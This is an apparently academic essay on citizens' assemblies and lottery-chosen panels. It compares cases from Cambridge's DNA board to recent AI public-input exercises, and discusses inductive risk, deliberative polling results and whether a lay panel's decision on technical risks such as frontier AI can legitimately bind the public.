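Paris created a permanent citizens' assembly in 2021, made up of 100 residents chosen by lottery to serve for a year. It can draft a "citizens' bill", which the elected Council of Paris then debates and votes on. In 2024 the council passed the first of these, on homelessness. Councillors are free to vote no, but a required vote puts more pressure on them than a required reply, since each has to take a public position.

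The OECD's *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* includes another option of requiring a panel before an authority makes certain kinds of decisions. This would prevent authorities from consulting the public only when they expected a favourable answer.

### The cases compared

The table grades each panel by what its convenor committed to beforehand, regardless of what happened later. The Cambridge and French cases are hard to place. No rule required the Cambridge council to reply to its board, but the council had to decide something before the moratorium ended. The French promise was firmer for regulations than for laws.

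| Panel | Convenor | Mandate | Result | Uptake | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge board, 1976–77 | City of Cambridge | Advise on the safety of DNA research | Allow it under conditions | Council made the conditions law | Answered |
| Danish consensus conferences, from 1987 | Danish Board of Technology | Inform parliament and the public | Agreed reports | Some laws followed; influence mostly unproven | Informing |
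| US telecommunications panel, 1997 | Universities and non-profit groups | None | Broad statement | None | Informing |
| NICE Citizens Council, 2002–2015 | NICE | Advise NICE's board on values | Reports and votes | Mixed; board rejected the rule of rescue | Answered |
| Nuclear waste jury, 2016 | South Australian government | Input "central" to the decision | No, by about two thirds | Government dropped the plan | Answered |
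| Irish assembly on abortion, 2016–17 | Irish parliament | Committee, debate and government response | Allow abortion | Referendum and new law | Answered |
| Reactor panel, 2017 | South Korean government | President would respect the result | Finish two reactors | Construction resumed | Promised |
| East Belgium, since 2019 | Regional parliament | Reply and reasons required by decree | Recommendations on several subjects | Varies by recommendation | Answered |
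| French climate convention, 2019–20 | President Macron | Pass proposals on "without a filter" | 149 proposals | Disputed; many weakened or left out | Promised, in part |
| Paris assembly, since 2021 | City of Paris | Council votes on a citizens' bill | Bill on homelessness | Council passed it | Answered |
| NICE Listens, since 2021 | NICE | Inform executives and board | Recommendations on four topics | One feeds into a larger survey | Informing |
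| Meta's forums, since 2022 | Meta | Public response, non-binding | Survey results | Possibly one product feature | Answered |
| Virtual worlds panel, 2023 | European Commission | Advise on policy | 23 recommendations | Commission cited them in its own plan | Informing |
| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and a partner | Experiment | 75 principles | One experimental model | Informing |
| AI risk ranking, 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project | OpenAI would consider and respond | Ranked concerns | Written reply, no specific changes | Answered |
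| Belgian AI panel, 2024 | Belgian foreign ministry | Advise on policy | Nine messages | Friendly remarks, no specific promise | Informing |
| Taiwanese AI poll, 2024 | Digital ministry | "References" for policy | Support for strict platform rules | May have helped an anti-fraud law | Informing |
| Model behaviour survey, 2025 | OpenAI | Input to its rules | Rankings of responses | Some rule changes | Informing |
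| Swiss AI assembly, 2025 | EPFL and University of Geneva | Advise | 20 proposals | No commitment | Informing |

Of the 19 panels, nine could only inform debate, eight gave advice that somebody had to answer, and two received a promise. None made a decision with legal force of its own, and no panel on AI received more than a promised reply.

No randomly selected panel in the table has set a binding limit on a technology, even though Česnulaitytė found that technology was among the most common subjects for national panels, especially between 1995 and 2005. The Cambridge board's conditions became binding, but its members were not chosen by lottery. The South Korean panel was chosen by lottery, but it decided only whether to finish two reactors, not how safe they had to be. The French members proposed a moratorium on 5G, but Macron refused.

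## Whether lay panels can judge technical risk

Governments and companies that keep the final decision can argue that lay people don't understand technical dangers well enough to rule on them. Supporters of lay panels often reply that members don't need to, because experts can estimate a risk and citizens can decide how much of it to accept. This reply is only partly right, because experts often have to decide which mistakes would be worse before they can estimate a risk, and that decision depends on values as well as facts.

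### Citizens choose the aims

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a division of labour between citizens and experts. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), he argues that citizens are "in the driver's seat" if they choose a society's aims and everyone else faithfully pursues them. The aims must be reasonably definite, and citizens must also decide how to trade them off when they conflict. NICE's Citizens Council met only part of this standard in its report on the rule of rescue, because it did not weight its 11 factors.

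Christiano argues that people disagree so much about basic values that no society has a publicly accepted test of moral expertise. He doesn't claim that citizens are especially wise about values. Some people may well have better moral judgement than others, but giving those people more official power would favour their interests over everyone else's.

Christiano is less confident that citizens understand the means. According to a post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he admits that voters don't know enough to choose between a free-trade candidate and a protectionist one.

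The philosopher Christiano used to think it was enough for experts to pursue citizens' aims, even if citizens couldn't tell whether they were doing so. Another philosopher, Prijić-Samaržija, persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable grounds for confidence, and a way to respond when they lose it. Christiano thinks they can get this without becoming experts themselves, because rival specialists and parties have an incentive to expose each other's bad science. *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković 2015) quotes his description of how knowledge reaches the public, in which an economist explains a finding to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or journalist, who explains it to everyone else.

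Lay panels can judge technical risk only if some of the people who understand the technology are free to contradict the others. If a few companies employ most of the specialists, a serious error may go unreported.

### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner challenged the idea that scientists can leave values to others. He pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of poison, but less sure that a batch of belt buckles was sound.

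Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about the question in that way at all.

A simple calculation shows where values enter. Suppose that wrongly calling a product safe does harm M, and wrongly calling it dangerous does harm F. Calling it safe then has the lower expected harm if:

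probability that it is safe > M ÷ (M + F)

If poisoning patients is as bad as throwing away a harmless drug, a scientist can accept that a drug is harmless when the probability that it is harmless is above 50%. If poisoning patients is 999 times as bad, that probability must be above 99.9%. Laboratory results cannot determine how much worse one mistake is than the other.

Rudner pointed out that even if scientists only report a probability and let somebody else decide whether it is high enough, they have already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. They can make a safer claim, and leave more of the decision to other people, by reporting a range. It takes much less evidence to say that a risk lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 than to say that it is 1 in 10,000, though people may find the range harder to use.

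### The rat livers

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term Carl Hempel introduced in 1965. Hempel focused on the point at which scientists accept a theory. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that the same risk arises earlier, when scientists choose methods, classify data and interpret results.

Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats different doses for two years and published the results in 1978. Regulators relied heavily on the number of female rats with liver tumours. A pathologist re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three examinations produced different counts. The seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some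 slides, so they voted and called any result with at least four votes a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

If a pathologist counts every borderline slide as cancer, there will be some false positives, which may lead to unnecessary and expensive regulation, while counting none of them will produce false negatives, which may leave the public exposed to a real danger. Scientists can often avoid favouring either outcome by examining slides without knowing which animals received the chemical. This did not fully work for dioxin, because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

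The experts also disagreed about the effects of low doses. Some assumed that dioxin, like many poisons, is harmless below a threshold. Others assumed that, as with radiation, the risk of cancer shrinks with the dose but never disappears. The study was too small to settle the matter. Countries that assumed a threshold set limits about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the United States.

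The philosopher Ernan McMullin thought that the people who apply science, not the scientists, should weigh the consequences of error. Douglas replies that some of the choices that require this weighing never come to public attention. For example, a lay panel would normally see a count of tumours but not the borderline slides behind it.

### What remains of the division

Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands but not what counts as evidence, so inductive risk does not make expert knowledge a matter of opinion. Wanting dioxin to be safe, for example, is no reason to believe that it is. Values also matter little when the chance of error is tiny or when a mistake would not affect anyone outside the field.

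Citizens can't read a liver slide, but a pathologist has no special authority to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed danger. The two groups therefore have to talk both before and after the experts finish their work. A panel could first say how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, in its view, and the experts could choose their methods accordingly. Where the data already exist, the experts could show the panel the result with the borderline cases counted both ways.

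A panel would not have time to review every choice of this kind. The experts would have to pick out the ones that change the answer most, such as the choice between the two dioxin models. Picking them also takes judgement, so it would help to have experts with different views do it.

### America in One Room

Whether lay people can do their share of this work is partly an empirical question. The best-documented experiment is America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that 526 registered voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and that all but three completed the event. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions over the same period without receiving the briefing papers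 or joining the discussions.

Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers classified 26 as extremely polarised, meaning that at least 15% of one party chose 0, at least 15% of the other chose 10, and most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their own extremists.

The table gives average scores before and after the discussions for four of the 26 proposals.

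| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| More visas for low-skilled workers | 4.5 → 6.4 | 7.3 → 8.2 | 2.8 → 1.8 |
| Taxes or market incentives to cut emissions | 4.2 → 5.2 | 8.0 → 8.2 | 3.8 → 3.0 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.9 → 3.2 | 3.1 → 3.3 |

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the parties moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals. The control group hardly changed, so events in the news can't explain most of these shifts. On refugees, both parties moved to the left, becoming less willing to cut admissions, but Republicans moved much further. Participants moved to the right on economic questions.

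Fishkin and colleagues also report gains in participants' knowledge. In earlier deliberative polls that separated information from discussion, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all, so discussion seems to matter more than reading. People may understand an argument better when they have to answer it, or they may be influenced by the people they meet.

Ten months later, most of the changes in policy views had faded, and the remaining difference from the control group was no longer clear. Fishkin and colleagues say this doesn't matter for a public consultation, which is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is a fair defence for a decision a government will make soon, but it is weaker for a limit meant to last for years, because the panel's members might no longer support the figure they chose.

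The experiment did have one lasting effect, on candidate preference. A year later, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement.

### Do groups drift to extremes?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans. He calls this the law of group polarisation and gives two causes. If most members start on one side, the group hears more arguments for that side. Members also compare themselves with others and adjust their views to fit in.

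The Dallas event had safeguards against both. Experts with opposing views checked the briefing papers, and the moderators made sure groups discussed the arguments on each side. Participants gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires, not by a show of hands. The result shows that group polarisation can be avoided, but it may not apply to a consensus conference, where members have to agree on a text in front of each other.

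The 2008 National Citizens' Technology Forum was closer to the Danish format. Its topic was human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's bodies or minds. The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University and researchers at North Carolina State University selected 74 people from a pool of applicants and divided them among six sites across the United States. Participants received a 61-page background document that experts had checked, and their deliberations lasted about a month.

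Patrick Hamlett and Michael Cobb of North Carolina State University compared panelists' opinions before and after they took part. The university's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* reports that the share who were at least somewhat certain that the technologies' benefits outweighed their risks fell from 82% to 66%.

Under Sunstein's law, the large initial majority should have grown, but it shrank by about 12 people. This is evidence against a general drift to extremes, but the combined figures could hide one site becoming much more hostile while another became more enthusiastic. Without a control group, the effect of discussion is also hard to separate from that of the background document.

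Neither experiment shows how well lay people judge technical evidence. The researchers measured changes of opinion, and a change can be for the worse. A more direct test would be to give several panels the evidence from a scientific dispute that has since been settled, without telling them the outcome, and see how often they believe the right experts.

### How experts can steer a panel

Lay members can't check most of what they hear, so whoever chooses their witnesses has a lot of power. Equality by Lot's *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) quotes O'Malley, who had helped run a citizens' jury experiment, as saying the choice of experts was "highly significant". His view fits the case of the Danish panel on environmental economics, which repeated one persuasive witness almost word for word.

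An organiser can also influence members without choosing biased witnesses. Ivanković is concerned with framing effects, where people decide differently about the same choice when it is described differently. For example, an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 is the same as a risk of about 1 in 200 over 50 years, but the second figure sounds more alarming. Christiano's division of labour doesn't solve this problem, because citizens with clear values may still express them differently depending on how an expert puts the question.

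Briefing papers raise similar difficulties because members read them before they know enough to notice what is missing. Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, found that participants in the 2008 forum did at least notice the organisers' power over them and negotiated it, which affected the quality of the discussion. Most regarded the forum as a research project and did not expect it to have much political effect.

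One safeguard is to let members choose their own witnesses, which makes it harder for a convenor to exclude critics. But members can choose badly, and the South Australian jury ended up with four economists who all opposed the waste store. Another safeguard is to have experts who disagree answer the same questions. In Dallas, small groups agreed on questions for panels of competing experts and could send further questions to neutral fact-checkers. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. This suggests there was little obvious pressure, but people may not notice subtle framing.

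The choice of experts can also mislead a panel. If 95 of 100 specialists agree and the organisers invite one from each side, the panel may think the field is evenly divided. If they invite only the majority, the panel may never hear a serious objection. The organisers could invite both sides and tell members how common each view is.

An independent oversight board can check the witness list, the briefing papers and the wording of the questions. It should include people who disagree about the technology, as the advisory committee in Dallas did for the topics discussed there. It also needs the power to change the programme before the panel meets.

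### Should the most competent decide?

Some philosophers think that safeguards are not enough and that people who know more should have more power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people believe that most classical theories of democracy require more of citizens than we can reasonably expect.

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He compares voters to a criminal jury. A defendant has a right to jurors who pay attention to the evidence and understand it, because a careless verdict could ruin an innocent person's life. Brennan argues that citizens have a similar right to competent political decisions. Governments could satisfy it, for example, by giving extra votes to people who pass a test. If he is right, people exposed to a dangerous technology could object to a panel that didn't understand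 it, even if the panel had been chosen fairly.

Brennan's argument is stronger against elections than against lay panels. A voter has little reason to study an issue, because one vote among millions almost never changes the result. Fishkin and colleagues point out that a panel member is one of a few hundred people at most, and receives balanced information and time to discuss it. Brennan himself counts a lottery as a possible form of epistocracy, if the people drawn have to learn about the issues before they vote.

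Christiano raises a different objection, that any official standard of political competence will be partisan because people disagree about what a competent person would know. The objection applies best to decisions about values. Societies have widely accepted standards for toxicologists and reactor engineers, so his objection gives no reason to let a lay panel overrule these experts on a measurement.

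### Can diversity replace expertise?

Hélène Landemore, the political theorist who criticised AI companies for neglecting public input, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large and varied group can make better decisions than a small group of able people, because its members approach problems in different ways. Random selection is a good way to get this variety when nobody knows in advance which approaches will be useful.

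She draws on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, each person starts with a possible solution and improves it until they get stuck. The next person tries to improve the result. Under certain assumptions, a randomly chosen group does better than a group made up of the best individual problem-solvers.

Suppose the best possible design for a safety system scores 100. The best engineer can improve any design to 90 but runs out of ideas there. A weaker engineer usually gets stuck at 60 but knows the one change that turns a 90 into 100. Ten copies of the best engineer would stop at 90, but the best engineer and the weaker one would reach 100 together.

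The theorem depends heavily on those copies. Hong and Page draw their problem-solvers from a very large population in which each type appears many times, so the "best" group consists of people who all get stuck in the same place. The random group is large enough to contain somebody who can improve any imperfect solution. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected, and that its mathematics gives no real support to claims about diversity in human groups.

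Diversity may still be useful despite Thompson's criticism, but Landemore needs other evidence for it. The model is also a poor fit for a panel on risk because it assumes that everybody can recognise a better solution when they see one. Lay members may be unable to tell whether a new estimate of a reactor's safety is better than the old one, and they may disagree about what "better" means when deciding how much risk to accept.

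A diverse panel may still notice things that experts overlook, because its members are likely to know how people work and whom a danger affects. The Cambridge board, for instance, wanted laboratory technicians represented on the committees that oversaw the research.

### Very small probabilities

Technical risks often involve probabilities far outside everyday experience. Most people can imagine a 1 in 10 chance because they have seen such chances come up. Annual risks of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million both look like "almost never" to someone thinking about their own life. In a country of 60 million people who were all exposed, about 6,000 people a year would die at the first level of risk and about 60 at the second.

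Organisers can make a risk easier to judge by giving the expected number of deaths and comparing the risk with familiar ones, as HSE did with traffic accidents and electrocution. But the choice of comparison can also influence the answer, since people may accept a risk more readily if an expert compares it with driving rather than a plane crash.

Experts have an advantage when they have plenty of records. They can estimate next year's traffic deaths quite well because accidents are common and conditions change slowly. For rarer dangers they depend on experiments, which quickly become impractical. The dioxin study had 50 female rats at each dose, and Douglas notes that this was too few to detect a 1% increase in cancer. With an increase of that size, the chance that none of the 50 rats would develop an extra cancer is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

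The researchers would have needed about 300 rats at that dose to have a 95% chance of seeing even one extra case, and about 3 million rats if the risk were 1 in 1 million. Douglas puts the cost of a two-year study of 200 rats at roughly $3 million, so a study of 3 million would cost about $45 billion at the same price per animal.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by testing a system's parts separately. Suppose a plant has two safety systems that each fail 1 time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, both will fail together 1 time in 1 million. But if one in ten failures of the first system comes from a flood that also disables the second, both will fail together about 1 time in 10,000. Engineers who overlooked the flood would underestimate the risk of both failing by a factor of about 100, even if they had measured each system accurately.

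Experts therefore struggle to estimate small probabilities when an accident has never happened, they can't test for it directly, or they don't know how its causes are connected. All three conditions apply to the worst harms feared from frontier AI. Lay people are no better at estimating these probabilities, but the experts' advantage is much smaller than it is for traffic accidents. A panel could reasonably ask for a range of estimates with the assumptions behind each, and set conditions that don't depend on a precise figure, as the Cambridge board did.

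## Whether a lay panel's decision can bind everyone else

Even if a lay panel can judge a technical risk well, people outside it may ask why they should have to obey its decision. A limit on the risk from frontier AI would affect millions of people who were not on the panel that chose it. Nearly all panels have been advisory, so binding ones have mostly been debated by political theorists, although researchers have also begun to ask the public what it thinks.

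### Dahl's minipopulus

The American political scientist Robert Dahl took up the problem in 1985, using the control of nuclear weapons as his example. He argued against guardianship, the principle that only a small minority of citizens is qualified to govern, as Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* describes it. Nuclear strategy is a hard case for anyone who rejects guardianship, because few citizens know much about it and a mistake could kill millions.

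In a lecture adapted from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) argued that guardians would need both the moral and practical knowledge to achieve the public good and the "virtue" to pursue it. A missile specialist may lack the moral knowledge and have no more virtue than anyone else.

In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia*, Dahl (1987) accepted that most citizens lack the specialised knowledge needed to decide issues such as recombinant DNA, which the Cambridge board had already considered, and nuclear waste, which the South Australian jury considered later. He wanted citizens to be able to judge either the issue itself or the terms on which they could safely let others decide it.

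Dahl's solution was the "minipopulus", a group of perhaps 1,000 randomly selected citizens who would spend a year on one important issue, meeting by telecommunications. One minipopulus might set the agenda while several others each took a single subject. A committee of scholars would advise each group. Dahl wanted professional associations, not the government, to appoint scholars to such advisory roles, and he admitted he worried that he might be bringing back guardians in another form.

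The members of Dahl's minipopulus would rank the main options at the end of the year. He specified that it "would not be a lawmaking body", but officials who disagreed with it would have to explain why. The Irish parliament gave its assembly on abortion the same level of authority, in that its advice was not binding but required an answer.

In Dahl's view, the ranking would represent what the public would prefer if it were as well informed as the panel's members. The public's actual preferences might be different.

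### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks this gap between the informed panel and the actual public makes it undemocratic to give a panel binding power. Lafont, in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, starts from the principle that everyone who is subject to the law has an equal right to be its co-author. Her argument then has five steps:

1. At the start, a panel drawn by lottery holds roughly the same views as the public.
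2. The members hear evidence and discuss it, and many of them change their minds.
3. Everyone else misses the evidence and the discussion, so public opinion stays where it was.
4. A person outside the panel can't tell whether its majority shares her interests, values and aims, and may discover that it opposes them.
5. If the decision binds her anyway, she has to obey people she did not choose, for reasons she has not examined.

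Lafont calls this blind deference. She concludes in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) that binding panels would make the political system as a whole less legitimate.

A panel is most useful when deliberation changes its members' minds, but that is also when its views stop matching the public's. Suppose 60% of the public opposes a project, and a panel of 100 begins with 60 opponents and 40 supporters. After hearing the evidence, 25 opponents change sides, and the panel votes 65 to 35 in favour. If that vote were binding, the project would go ahead even though 60% of the public still opposed it. If nobody had changed sides, the panel would have matched the public, but an ordinary survey could have given the same answer.

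Large shifts do happen, as Republicans' change of view on refugees at America in One Room showed.

Referendums offer a rough test of whether voters agree with panels. In a symposium on Hélène Landemore's book *Open Democracy*, Christopher Achen writes that voters have usually rejected assemblies' proposals when publicity was adequate and turnout normal. In British Columbia, an assembly's proposal for electoral reform nearly passed in a first referendum that attracted little public discussion. Voters rejected reform by large margins in two later referendums that had more publicity.

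The Irish vote on abortion is evidence on the other side, since voters and assembly members supported change in similar proportions. Achen points out that the referendum left out the assembly's detailed recommendations, which he thinks were too liberal to pass.

Achen mainly blames self-selection for the defeats. More than 90% of the people invited to the Canadian and Dutch assemblies refused, and well-educated people's share of the seats was often more than double their share of the population. A panel can therefore differ from the public before it hears any evidence. Better recruitment could reduce that difference, but it would not answer Lafont's objection, which applies even to a perfectly representative sample.

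Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024) explain in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* that Lafont would still use panels to advise and to stimulate public debate, for example by contesting majority opinion or raising neglected issues. They doubt this would work well, because panels have to compete for attention with organisations that are much better at shaping debate.

A referendum on a panel's proposal would give everybody a vote. But Lafont (2017) argues that voters who don't know the panel's reasons would vote on their raw opinions, which could cancel out the benefit of the deliberation.

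### Panels as trusted guides

The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren think people can have good reasons to trust a panel. As Goldberg and colleagues summarise their argument, panel members are trustworthy guides because they can assess a proposal without fixed loyalties to a party or interest group.

In *Can deliberative minipublics address the cognitive challenges of democratic citizenship?*, Warren and Gastil develop the idea that a panel could serve as a "trusted information proxy", a source that people rely on when they can't study a subject themselves. Nobody has time to study most of the public decisions that affect them, so citizens already trust others to decide on their behalf, often with little help in choosing whom to trust. Mar and Gastil (2021) describe using a panel this way as an efficient way for voters to get information from their peers during elections.

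The panel of 100 illustrates how an outsider might use such a guide. Of the 60 members who began as opponents, 35 still opposed the project at the end. An opponent outside the panel who learned this would have little reason to follow the majority, because most people who started with her view had kept it. If 50 of the 60 had changed sides, she would have a strong reason to reconsider. Organisers could make this comparison possible by recording members' views at the start and publishing how each group voted.

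Ballange (2024) sets two conditions for trusting a panel. Its deliberations must be open to the public throughout, and its members must be able to justify the outcome to people who did not take part. The Danish conferences met the first condition only partly, because the panel questioned experts in public but wrote its report in private. However, members who deliberate in public may find it harder to change their minds or may face pressure from campaigners.

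These replies are good reasons to listen to panels but weaker reasons to give them binding power, because voters can ignore a panel's advice if it proves unreliable but cannot ignore the law.

### Why knowing better is not enough

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that people must obey someone because that person knows what ought to happen. A doctor may be right that a patient should stop smoking, for example, but has no right to confiscate the cigarettes.

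Estlund's point that knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to rule counts against Jason Brennan's proposal to give competent people more power. It also counts against the common argument that a lay panel may bind everyone because its members have studied the issue. If six weekends of studying reactors gave a panel that right, a committee of engineers who have studied them for 30 years would have a stronger claim to it. Anyone who denies that the engineers' knowledge entitles them to rule has to deny it for the panel too.

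The panel has one advantage over the engineers, because its members were chosen by lottery and other people could have learned the same things if they had been drawn instead. Outsiders therefore don't have to accept that a permanent class of people is better suited to decide. This may make the panel's rule less insulting, but the panel still needs to give others a positive reason to obey it.

Whoever sets the limit now needs such a reason too. HSE could point to powers it held under laws passed by Parliament. An AI company's staff may understand their models better than anyone else, but by Estlund's reasoning this gives them no right to decide how much danger other people should face. Lafont's objection also applies to them, because the public did not choose them and often can't examine their reasons. A panel's claim to authority could be imperfect and still be better than the company's.

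### An equal chance of being chosen

Landemore bases part of her case for panels on political equality. Elections tend to favour people with money, education and connections, whereas a lottery can give everyone the same chance of a seat. GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens* calls this "an equal chance to rule", and many supporters of sortition make the same argument. Landemore thinks citizens can be equal over time, even though only a few hold power at any moment, because new members regularly replace old ones.

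In a large country, each adult has a very small chance of ever serving on a panel. If a country with 50 million adults draws a new panel of 150 every year, it will fill 9,000 seats over 60 years, which gives each adult roughly a 1 in 5,600 chance. If it instead ran ten of Dahl's groups of 1,000 each year, it would fill 600,000 seats, and the chance would rise to only about 1.2%.

Each voter in a national election has hardly any influence, but all voters have it at the same time, whereas a lottery for panel seats gives influence only to the people selected. An equal chance of power also can't be enough for legitimacy. If a country chose an absolute monarch by lottery, every citizen would have an equal chance to rule, but everyone except the winner would have no say after the draw.

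Daniela Cammack, who studies ancient Greek democracy, makes a related criticism in the symposium that Mansbridge introduced. Anyone who wants to can take part in an election or an open meeting, so it is reasonable to infer that those who stay away are comfortable with others deciding. That inference fails under a lottery, which excludes nearly everyone regardless of what they want.

Another contributor, Peter Stone, objects that Landemore's system leaves the people as a whole no important role. Landemore rejects this reading and writes that the whole system needs moments when everyone can authorise it through a referendum, because citizens should be equal now as well as over time. Although she is one of the strongest supporters of lawmaking by lottery, even she doesn't think an equal chance of being selected is enough to make the system legitimate.

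### Delegation by an elected legislature

An elected legislature could pass a law giving a panel the final say on a particular question. The panel's authority would then come from voters through their representatives, as a safety regulator's does. The philosopher Joshua Cohen, writing in the same symposium, points out that elected institutions authorised all of Landemore's modern examples, and suggests that panels may owe part of their legitimacy to this connection.

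*Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) proposes a permanent version. Elected legislators would use their expertise to put forward the options, and large, randomly selected juries, whose members have no career at stake, would choose between them. Such a jury could choose between several draft limits for AI risk without having to write one itself.

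Delegation answers much of Lafont's objection. People who dislike a panel's decision can vote for representatives who promise to change the law, and they defer to the panel no more blindly than they defer to a regulator whose staff they have never met. Dahl's concern with the terms of delegation still applies, so the law would have to specify the question the panel decides, how long its decision lasts and how the legislature can overrule it.

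A legislature could restrict a panel's choice. Suppose it asks the panel to choose a maximum annual risk of death between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million. The legislature has already ruled out anything more dangerous than 1 in 10,000, and voters can hold it responsible for that. A narrower range would leave more of the decision to elected politicians and less to the panel.

Politicians might also delegate to escape blame. Achen repeats the charge that Irish politicians committed "an act of political cowardice" by using assemblies to deflect blame for defying the Catholic Church. Landemore replies that the assembly was necessary if politicians would not have acted without it. Both can be right about Ireland, where voters made the final decision. If a panel's decision were fully binding, voters might find it harder to work out whom to blame.

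Letting the legislature overrule the panel would keep it responsible, but could make the panel's mandate meaningless if politicians overruled it whenever they disagreed. Landemore warns that adding lottery-chosen bodies without reducing the power of elected ones could lead to paralysis and rival claims to legitimacy. One compromise would be to let the panel's decision take effect unless the legislature rejected it in a recorded vote within a fixed period. A national legislature could delegate only its own powers, so this would not settle how to represent people in other countries.

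### Members whom nobody can vote out

Voters can remove a politician who makes a bad decision, but a panel has usually disbanded before the results of its decision are known. Its members also don't face election, which may make unpopular decisions easier for them. The 2025 proposal for juries favours short terms because its author fears that bodies chosen by lottery could become as polarised, insular and corrupt as elected legislatures. Short terms give lobbyists less time to cultivate members, but they make it even harder to hold members responsible for a risk limit whose effects may take years to appear.

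The legal scholar Ethan Leib compares panel members with trial jurors, whom voters can't remove either. Members of both bodies have to answer each other's arguments, which Leib calls discursive accountability. Jurors also work within an institution that supervises them, which he calls structural accountability. A judge controls the proceedings, and jurors know they are supposed to decide on the evidence rather than in their own interest.

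Citizens' assemblies usually leave members to work out their own role. Leib cites figures on how the 150 members of the French climate convention saw theirs. Only 22 said they spoke for the public, while 25 said they spoke for people like themselves and 24 for a cause. Another 35% said they spoke only for themselves. Leaving the role undefined may be acceptable in an advisory panel, because someone else will weigh the competing interests. Before giving a panel power over others, a convenor should at least tell members whose interests they have to consider, and Leib suggests an oath.

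He also thinks juries may be better at structured discussion of facts or single issues than at open-ended policy. If so, a binding panel would be safer with a narrow question, but a narrow question gives more power to whoever writes it. *A Randomly Selected Chamber*, by Vandamme and Verret-Hamelin, observes that panels usually depend on elected governments to organise them and to act on their recommendations.

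A convenor can sometimes determine the result simply by leaving out an option. Suppose 100 panel members consider strict, medium and loose risk limits and have these preferences:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Strict | Medium | Loose |
| 25 | Medium | Strict | Loose |
| 35 | Loose | Medium | Strict |

The medium limit would beat the strict one by 60 votes to 40 and the loose one by 65 to 35. But if the convenor offered only the strict and loose limits, the strict limit would win by 65 to 35. If the panel were advisory, somebody could notice the missing option before the decision became final, whereas a binding vote would make the convenor's choice of options part of the law.

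Permanent bodies can reduce this dependence. Dahl wanted one minipopulus to set the agenda, and the citizens' council in East Belgium already chooses subjects for other panels. Vandamme and Verret-Hamelin propose a permanent chamber chosen by lottery alongside an elected one. Members of a one-off panel could instead have the right to add options, including refusing to choose any limit.

### Whether the public would accept a binding panel

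Surveys can show whether a binding panel would be likely to face resistance. They can't settle the philosophical dispute over whether it has the right to bind everyone else, because people may accept a body that has no right to rule or reject one that does.

The largest study, *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (Pilet, Bol and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 15,406 adults in 15 Western European countries in March and early April 2020. Respondents rated the idea of letting randomly selected citizens make decisions "instead of politicians" from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good). The paper reports an overall median of 4.32, but this is probably the mean, because respondents could choose only whole numbers.

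Opinion was divided, with about 18% of respondents choosing 0 and 6% choosing 10. In Denmark the median was 3 and at least a quarter of respondents chose 0, so the country's history of consensus conferences had not made people keen to give panels power. Across all the countries, support barely correlated with how many assemblies a respondent's country had held since 1990.

Support was higher among people who had less education, felt less competent in politics, or had a low opinion of political elites. People who accept invitations to panels tend to have the opposite profile, so a binding panel might appeal most to the people least likely to sit on it.

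Pilet and colleagues asked only about panels that replace politicians, fearing that even people who disliked panels would approve of an advisory one because it seemed harmless. The low score they found therefore can't separate opposition to binding power from opposition to panels in general.

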